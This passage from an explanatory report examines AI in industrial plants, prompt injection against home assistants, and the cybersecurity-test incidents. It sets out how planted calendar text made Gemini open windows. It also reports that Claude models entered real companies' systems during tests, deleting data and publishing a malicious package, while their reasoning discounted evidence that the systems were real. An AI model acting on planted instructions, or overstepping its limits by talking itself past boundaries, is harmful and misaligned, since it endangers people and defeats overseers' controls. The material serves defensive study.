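| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Improving workflows, analysing plant data and detecting threats |

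According to CISA, predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3, while language models typically work in layers 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

Companies keep office and plant networks apart so that a break-in at the office does not give an intruder control of a valve. Office computers receive email and open web pages, so intruders have many ways in. Plant controllers may run for decades, and many older ones carry out any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. Companies often put a buffer network between the two, where each side can leave data for the other without a direct connection. The separation also keeps the plant running when the office network fails, since a controller can go on filling a tank by itself.

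Many plants also have a separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure passes a set limit. It does the same job as the speed monitor on a robot arm, and engineers assign its functions the same integrity levels.

AI has made the separation more important. In August 2026, US agencies warned that intruders were using AI to attack plant controllers in sectors such as water and energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). AI models also reached a control network and moved equipment in an isolated laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

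### Four principles for plant owners

The first principle is to understand AI, particularly how it fails. A model can become less accurate when the plant changes and no longer matches the training data. Faulty sensor readings can make its output wrong, and an intruder might manipulate it through prompt injection. Staff may come to depend on it and forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training people to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

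The second principle is to consider whether the plant needs AI, since an established technology may do the job with less complexity. The agencies give the invented example of a system meant to predict a generator's failure 30 days in advance. Before buying it, the owner sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The only risk listed for a wrong prediction is that someone replaces a part too early. The example is cautious, since a system that adjusted the generator's output would carry many more risks.

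An owner may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. This AI may need an internet connection. CISA tells owners to ask vendors for a list of the software components, find out where any models run, and insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Owners should decide who is responsible for the AI system, audit it regularly and try it on test equipment before using it in a working plant. They should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to its non-AI system. Existing international technical standards offer limited help because they mostly concern AI in office computing.

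The fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe mechanisms, starts from the position that people remain responsible for safety. Owners should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that an investigator can tell whether a person or a model changed a setting.

### Language models and safety decisions

In a table of risks, the agencies say that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. This is their firmest statement about language models in a document that mostly lists things for companies to consider.

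The agencies' statement covers only functional safety, which is how they define safety. Under that definition, a language model should not decide whether a boiler shuts down when the pressure rises. The statement does not rule out letting a language model adjust the boiler's target temperature within safe limits, although other parts of the guidance discourage that without a person involved.

The distinction between advising on a safety decision and making one is less clear in a control room. Suppose an alarm sounds and the operator asks a language model what it means. The model answers that a sensor has probably failed, and the operator carries on. The operator made the decision, but a false answer from the model could have determined it.

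Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so some of the agencies' concern about invented answers may be out of date. Proving that a model is safe enough is still difficult, because integrity level 2 would require millions of hours of testing. Inspecting the model cannot easily replace that testing. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools that try to explain a model's decisions would be adequate for industrial plants.

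### Data out, but no standing way in

CISA advises plant owners to push data out to the AI system instead of letting the AI system retrieve it. Plant equipment sends selected readings or summaries to the buffer network, and the AI works on those copies. CISA also recommends one-way transfer for data going to the business network. With these measures, the AI has no permanent connection that an intruder could use to reach the controllers.

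This advice about data also limits what an agent can control. An agent that receives only exported readings can analyse them, but its tool calls cannot reach a valve because it lacks connection, the first of the six conditions for physical action. Someone has to read its recommendation and enter the change at the operator's screen.

Exporting data is also risky. Network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of plant startup and shutdown stay accurate for years and would help an intruder plan an attack. Even short-lived data, such as pressure and flow readings, can persist longer than intended if a company trains a model on it. The agencies therefore want owners to know where their data goes and whether a vendor can use it.

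The guidance allows companies to use AI that acts on the plant directly, but it recommends limiting active control "without a human in the loop", partly because of delay and partly because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. It also advises owners whose AI changes the control logic itself to build in points where a person steps in, for instance when a reading crosses a threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

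### What plants have installed

The AI now used in most US nuclear plants reads documents. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry organisations in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one assistant that uses regulations, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and another for operating experience. NIVA is meant to help plant operators find information in large numbers of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

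Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations, and that most have accepted. The AI system, NIVA, finds information, while operators still control the reactor.

In late 2024, Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, received eight Nvidia processors to run an earlier Atomic Canyon tool, The Markup reported in *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The plant's owner hoped the tool would cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

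The nuclear industry has been slow to go further. Primer, a researcher quoted in Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, expected humans to keep overseeing AI for the foreseeable future and AI to have no part in safety functions. Remote automatic control of a reactor is itself new in the US, where engineers at Purdue University were the first to adjust a reactor's power that way in real time (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*).

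At chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, AI recommends settings for running the process with less energy, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik, whose Oxeno business runs the system, described it in November 2026. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states of the plant, then trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models take in live readings and show their recommendations on a dashboard within seconds. In the first applications, the plants used about 6% less steam per unit of product.

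Several AI agents from the Japanese company Yokogawa directly control the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). The unit uses a liquid called an amine to remove acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa first trained and checked the agents in a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. Initial results showed 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions.

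Yokogawa's agents learned by trial and error to control a single process. They are not language models, which do a much wider range of tasks. Text planted in an email or a maintenance report would not affect a controller that takes only plant readings as input, although false readings could still cause it to act wrongly.

Honeywell (2026) proposes to automate more. Its Experion Cognition platform makes recommendations and automated decisions, and its agents act on the operator's behalf when something in the process goes wrong. Honeywell demonstrated it at a working Borouge petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. How well the project fits the agencies' advice depends on which actions an operator had to confirm, and the announcement does not make this clear.

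### Whether advice gives up efficiency

Companies that want AI to control equipment directly argue that keeping a person in the loop wastes much of what the AI could save. Google's data centres are the best-known case. From 2016, a system from its sister company DeepMind recommended cooling settings to staff, who found them too much effort to carry out. In 2018 Google announced that a new version was adjusting the cooling directly. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them before use. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

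The staff might have tired of the earlier arrangement because of the time needed to check recommendations. If a system issues one every five minutes and an operator needs two minutes to check it, checking takes up 40% of the operator's time.

- The operator receives 60 ÷ 5 = 12 recommendations an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour shift.
- Checking them takes 12 × 2 = 24 minutes of every hour.

An operator with other work to do will skip some of the recommendations, so the plant loses savings, or approve them without reading them properly, so the plant loses the protection that approval was meant to provide.

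The published results do not show how much efficiency is at stake. Fadhili's saving in steam and amine is larger than Evonik's saving in steam, but the plants run different processes and started from different levels of waste. Both sets of figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. Evonik's team also sees potential long-term savings of 9 to 18% from a system that leaves the decision to the operator. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports up to 20% more efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs for Ruwais, but these are projections from a trial.

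The harm caused by an operator's delay depends on the process. A distillation column that takes hours to settle is little affected if the operator spends ten minutes considering a change. Honeywell reports that in several pilots its platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. That will often be long enough for an operator to approve a response, which weakens the case for letting the agent act alone.

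A company can also have people approve a range of settings instead of each change. For example, the AI might adjust a temperature between 80 and 85 °C on its own but would need an operator's approval to go outside that range. This keeps most of the AI's speed and lets operators concentrate on unusual cases. It works only if the conventional control system enforces the range and the AI cannot widen it. Someone also has to check combinations of settings, since two temperatures that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

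### When approval becomes routine

Asking people for fewer approvals does not ensure that they consider each one carefully. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, even an accurate model can raise more false alarms than real ones. For example, if a model checks a pump 1,000 times, the pump has a fault during one check, and the model detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, it will raise about ten false alarms on average for that one fault.

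- Real faults produce 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 alarms on average.
- Healthy checks produce 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%.

An operator who dismissed every alarm from this model would be right in about ten cases out of eleven but would miss every fault. When a model gives good advice for months, operators form the opposite habit of accepting its recommendations, because they have little reason to question the next one. Requiring a click will not prevent either habit. An owner could test for them by including a few known bad recommendations in training exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

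Honeywell argues that experienced operators are retiring and that agents can help less experienced ones run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. The shortage is a problem for industry, but this solution makes newcomers responsible for catching the agent's mistakes. Someone who has never run the plant without the agent will find it harder to recognise bad advice, and even harder to take over. The agencies list practice as one benefit of keeping people in the loop, because it maintains the skills operators need in an emergency.

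The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Manual operation may be the weaker fallback. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey, cited by an industry coalition, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. If only the AI has failed, conventional automation should be able to run the process for much longer, but the switch may not be smooth. Evonik explains that plants often run with a margin to protect product quality, and that its models save energy by finding how much of that margin the plant can do without. If the AI stops while a process is running close to a limit, the conventional controller needs settings that restore the margin, and operators need to have practised the switch.

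## Hidden instructions that reached household devices

The agencies advise industrial plants to keep software that reads outside text away from the equipment. But a household assistant often reads emails and calendar entries, some of them from strangers, and can also switch on the boiler. Anyone who can message the household can therefore send text to a model that controls devices.

### Reading and obeying

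A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages the application fetches as one continuous run of text, and predicts what comes next. It is meant to follow the user's request and treat an email only as material to read, but nothing in the model enforces that difference. Prompt injection exploits this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it.

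Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats what someone typed as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix, because a language model has no separate place for commands. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

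The harm then depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can only summarise emails, planted text can produce a false summary. For a model that can also call action tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In a home with connected devices, the attacker could open a window without breaking into its controller, because the command is valid and comes from a trusted account.

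### What the invitation study did

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to test Google's Gemini assistants for the web and for phones, and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. An attacker needed only the victim's email address to send an invitation or an email. When the assistant later looked up the user's appointments, it read the planted text along with the real entries and then acted on it.

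The study covers 14 scenarios, three of which involve household devices: opening the windows, turning on the boiler and switching the lights. The others affect the user's phone, accounts or conversation with the assistant, for example by streaming video of the user over Zoom, finding the user's location, copying emails or deleting calendar events. The researchers used only their own accounts and premises. OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite*, which reposts WIRED's account, describes the demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up and the boiler came on.

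By linking the devices to the assistant, the owner had already given it access to them and permission to operate them. The task required little skill because a single simple command operates each device. A limit on the device would not have helped, because opening is a window's normal function. Requiring human approval could have prevented the action, but Nassi and colleagues write that Google's safeguards were ineffective or not yet in place at the time.

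### How the researchers rated the risks

The researchers adapted a cybersecurity method from the car industry, ISO/SAE 21434. They graded each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy harm from negligible to critical, and used the worst of the four grades as its impact. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3. These covered the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. They then used a matrix to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

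| Scenario | Impact and main reason | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical: someone could photograph the resident | Very likely | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate: a slight physical effect | Very likely | High |
| Switching the lights | Moderate: a slight physical effect | Very likely | High |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical: loss of privacy | Very likely | Critical |

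The windows received their top rating because of the risk to privacy. Their safety grade was one step lower, "severe", because a burglar could climb in. No scenario received a critical grade for safety, which applies only to threats to life. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats carried a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats on their own list, or 71%, are in that range.

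These ratings depend on the devices in the study as much as on the assistant. The same kind of planted text might turn on a boiler with a working thermostat, which would do little harm, or a portable heater beside a curtain, which could start a fire.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings, with videos, to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences, met the researchers in March and sent a statement for the paper in June. The work became public in August.

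In the statement, Google said it had extended confirmation requests to risky operations, including device control and actions that cross between applications. It said it had also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier model to flag malicious instructions in incoming content. Google reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and reported that the defences worked, but gave no figures. It described the scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on products already in use.

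Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the problem of hidden instructions would be "with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. He also called such attacks "exceedingly rare".

### Asking the user first

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) illustrates confirmation with a request to delete a day's calendar events. The assistant lists the events and waits for the user to agree. This interrupts the user, and a voice assistant that asks for confirmation before switching on a lamp is barely more convenient than the switch. Frequent requests also encourage users to approve actions out of habit.

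The request must show what the device is about to do. A hijacked model could misdescribe the action, so ordinary software should write the request from the tool call.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a button to reverse an action afterwards. They consider the countdown a last resort because it relies on the user to catch the attack. It doesn't help someone whose phone is in another room. Reversal works well for a light, but closing a window helps less if an intruder has already climbed in.

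### Filtering the incoming text

Google's classifiers inspect emails and files before Gemini uses them. Depending on what they find, Gemini can withhold the whole answer or leave out the suspicious part. A false alarm therefore leaves the user without a genuine email or an answer, while a missed attack reaches the model. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

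Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google keeps retraining its filters by generating variants of each newly discovered attack, training on some and testing on the rest. This should work well against variants of known attacks, but the test is less informative about new kinds of attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

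A filter also covers only the channels its developers thought of, and mobile machines take in instructions in other ways. In 2024, researchers found prompts that made robots run by language models act unsafely. Later work showed that misleading signs, which an email filter would not inspect, could influence vehicles or drones that use AI models to interpret camera images.

### Separating the reader from the part that acts

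Another approach is designed for the possibility that the model reading the email is fooled. One model receives only the user's request and plans the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the facts the plan needs. Ordinary software checks each call before it runs.

Suppose a user says, "Turn on the boiler an hour before my first meeting." The plan contains one calendar lookup and one boiler command, and the second model supplies only the time of the meeting. A planted instruction might falsify that time and make the boiler come on at 3 a.m., but it cannot add a command to open the window.

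This design doesn't suit requests such as "do what the landlord's email asks", where the email has to determine the actions. Such safeguards can also make agents worse at ordinary work. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a version for groups of agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, but on another the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than when each agent had its own safeguards.

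Nassi and colleagues propose a check that doesn't change the assistant's design. The system works through a request twice, with and without the outside text, and asks the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. This roughly doubles the computing and would also flag many harmless requests, since people often want an email to change what the assistant does.

### Taking permissions away

The simplest rule that David C passes on, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to open the windows, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's invitation isn't allowed to either. Software outside the model can enforce this even when the model tries to follow the planted instruction.

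Much of the appeal of a home assistant comes from combining the functions that this rule keeps apart. The request about the boiler and the first meeting would fail if a stranger had sent the meeting invitation. The owner can instead restrict the assistant more narrowly, for example by linking it to the lights but not the windows. Nassi and colleagues encourage users to do this but don't rely on it, because many people don't understand what they have allowed.

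The researchers estimated how much five combined defences would reduce the risk, including separating the parts of the assistant, checking inputs and outputs, and asking for confirmation. By their estimate, an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months of preparation.

- The six likelihood scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17.
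- An average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely", so the risk of opening the windows falls from critical to medium.
- One more point on any score would give 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the risk would be high.

An attacker who could prepare in under a month would add that point, and AI tools may well shorten preparation. The estimate also rests on the researchers' judgement of defences they proposed, so it does not measure the defences Google deployed.

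### How well the defences hold in 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, to test agents against prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. The scenarios included home automation, and one attempt aimed to open a garage door.

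Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had written in June 2025 that training on attacks had significantly improved the resistance of its Gemini 2.5 models, so the result is evidence against relying on training alone. However, the competition tested models rather than Google's assistant, which also has filters and confirmation requests. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

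Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess more, but could also send the same invitation to many homes. At a success rate of 0.5%, a thousand invitations would produce five successes on average.

Anthropic publishes more detailed results than most developers. VentureBeat reported the company's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later covered Opus 4.8, and The Decoder compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.

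| Model and setting | Number of attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
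| Opus 5, web browser | Not stated | 0% across 129 scenarios |

An attack's chance of success depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but quoting only that figure would give a very misleading impression of the same model using a graphical interface. Repeated attempts also matter, so the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep sending messages.

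Resistance to prompt injection did improve during 2026, at least for Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. The browser result for Opus 5 is the best in the table, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish immunity. As with the robot failures, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3 ÷ 129 ≈ 2.3%, and attackers will look for scenarios that the test left out.

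Google's assistant is harder to judge because Gavish's account gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often a planted invitation would still reach a confirmation request, or get past one. Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and that Google simulates attacks on its applications with and without each new defence.

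## Tests in which agents acted on real systems

Developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. These tests are supposed to run on closed networks. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations during such tests. Anthropic examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incidents involved no physical equipment, but they show that an agent can enter real systems when it treats them as part of an exercise.

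All four took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on another computer. The prompts did not specify which computers belonged to the exercise, and they told Claude that it had no internet access when the test environment was in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, while Fortune attributes it to Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that stop Anthropic's public models from helping with hacking, as is standard when developers measure what a model can do.

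### The four incidents

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, making the exercise impossible to solve. It tried to end the task with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it entered a third party's computer, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

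Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the correct target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. It described the company's website as real in its written reasoning, but assumed the site was part of the exercise. Four separate runs attacked the same company.

The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model then ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into unrelated systems. It eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

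Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026.

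### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic began searching its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

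The search relied on an AI agent and missed some records. Anthropic found the January incident in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator that agreed to investigate all four cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

### Evidence that the models discounted

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable in taking real systems for simulations. It revised this view in September and now finds that the models showed "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regrets using only what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

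To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, identifying 31% of the evidence as real during its experiments and 66% when shown each piece separately.

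Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with edited text to see what would have stopped the models.

| Change to the record | Model | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the systems were real | Mythos 5 | No significant change in its actions |
| A direct statement that the system was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
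| A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | Mythos 5 | It stopped at once in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 40% |
| A notice on the real system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | The share of replays in which it used the system fell from about 69% to 23% |
| Permission to give up without penalty | Research model | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

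Mythos 5's statements changed more than its behaviour. At one point in the replays, signs of a real system made it write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Instructions worked much better than these signs, although a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. A safety rule given at the start of a long laboratory session could lose its effect in the same way.

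In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

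In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so it is hard to know how they would act on a real system.

### Cases at other companies

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model unintended internet access. Google has also confirmed that its Gemini model entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express (2026) reported three such companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

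Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests that had no working boundary. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had put barriers in place but its models got past them, so enforcing a boundary does not guarantee that it will hold.

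### A statement instead of a barrier

Anthropic's tests met the three conditions that an agent needs in order to act. The models had a connection to outside systems and the ability to use it, and no permission setting blocked them. The other three conditions used to compare cases are restraints, and none was effective. Nobody had to approve the models' actions, no separate system limited them, and in January the command to end the task failed.

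The main restraint was the statement in the prompt that the models had no internet access. It was false, and it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they had reached real systems. A working firewall would have blocked the connection whatever the models concluded. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

A monitor that relies on what the agent writes can fail for the same reason as the prompt. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The agent's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated, so it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Someone who approves an agent's commands to a machine should therefore check the commands and the machine's readings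 before reading the agent's explanation.

### When a simulator and a machine share an interface

Engineers often test control software in a simulator before using it on a real machine. If both accept the same commands, nobody has to rewrite the software for the real machine. An MCP server for an incubator might offer one tool for setting the temperature, with a configuration setting that sends the command to either a simulated incubator or a real one. The agent would see the same tool and the same kind of reply in both cases.

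Suppose a laboratory wants to test how an agent responds to overheating. It tells the agent to raise a simulated incubator to 45 °C, but someone has left the server connected to a real incubator. Even a careful agent might not notice, because a reply that the chamber is at 38 °C would look the same whether the incubator was real or simulated. The Claude models, by contrast, had many clues that they were on the real internet, including genuine security certificates and the names of real companies.

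A label such as "simulated" in the tool's replies would help, but a configuration error could make the label false. It is safer to keep the real incubator on a separate network and give the test agent no credentials for it. The laboratory could also fit a physical switch that a person must turn before the incubator accepts remote commands. These measures work even if the agent is wrong about whether the incubator is real.

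Training in simulation could also encourage bad habits. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes mostly involved fake websites and applications, and whether the habit would carry over to robots is unknown. But robot developers also use simulation heavily, and an agent that learns to ignore a simulated collision might ignore a real one too.

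The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would misuse a machine, because the models had instructions to break into something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Current models are also better at hacking than at controlling robots. Many machines have independent safety limits, which would still apply if an agent mistook a real machine for a simulated one. However, misuse of a machine could cause harm that is harder to reverse, such as an injury, whereas a company can often restore a deleted record from a backup.

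### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

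OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It restricts each training job's permissions, isolates the job from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models search for ways past these barriers. Monitoring software stops the job and alerts security staff if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

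### What a 35-second halt can stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if not. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), attributes the delay to a temporary store of earlier permission checks and says OpenAI is working towards an instant halt. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. The system covers research on frontier models, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

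Thirty-five seconds is fast for a computer intrusion that unfolds over hours. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its incident, and Anthropic reports that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

- In a 10-hour run, the model would take one action every 36,000 ÷ 1,881 ≈ 19 seconds.
- In a 34-hour run, it would take one every 122,400 ÷ 1,881 ≈ 65 seconds.

At that pace, the model could take at most about two more actions before the halt took effect. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, and in September OpenAI took 15 minutes to detect the problem. A halt also cannot undo earlier actions. Stopping Mythos 5 after it had published its package would not have removed the package from PyPI.

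A moving machine can do harm well before such a halt takes effect. At one metre per second, the robot dog that nearly hit a table in Project Fetch could have covered 35 metres in that time.

Halting the model, even instantly, might not stop the robot, because the halt blocks only new output. A script the model already started can keep running, and a pretrained policy can keep the robot walking at the last commanded speed. A machine therefore needs its own emergency stop, which acts on the motors or their power supply and does not depend on the model or the network.

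Some machines stop automatically when commands stop arriving. A central halt would therefore stop such a robot if the model commands it step by step, but not if it runs a stored script. Cutting the power isn't always safe either, because a humanoid may fall over and an arm may drop what it is holding, so the designer has to decide in advance how each machine should stop.

An emergency stop cuts power to the machine but does not halt the agent, which may repeat the command that caused the problem when someone restores the power. The operator should therefore stop the machine, then halt the agent before switching the machine back on.

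## Claude in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system

A developer such as OpenAI can halt a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that a customer runs on a closed network. In 2026, this became a central point in two lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude was then the language model in Maven Smart System, the software US forces use to find targets, choose weapons and order strikes. The military used it in the war against Iran, which began hours after the US government announced a ban on Anthropic's products. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models.

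### From data feeds to a strike order

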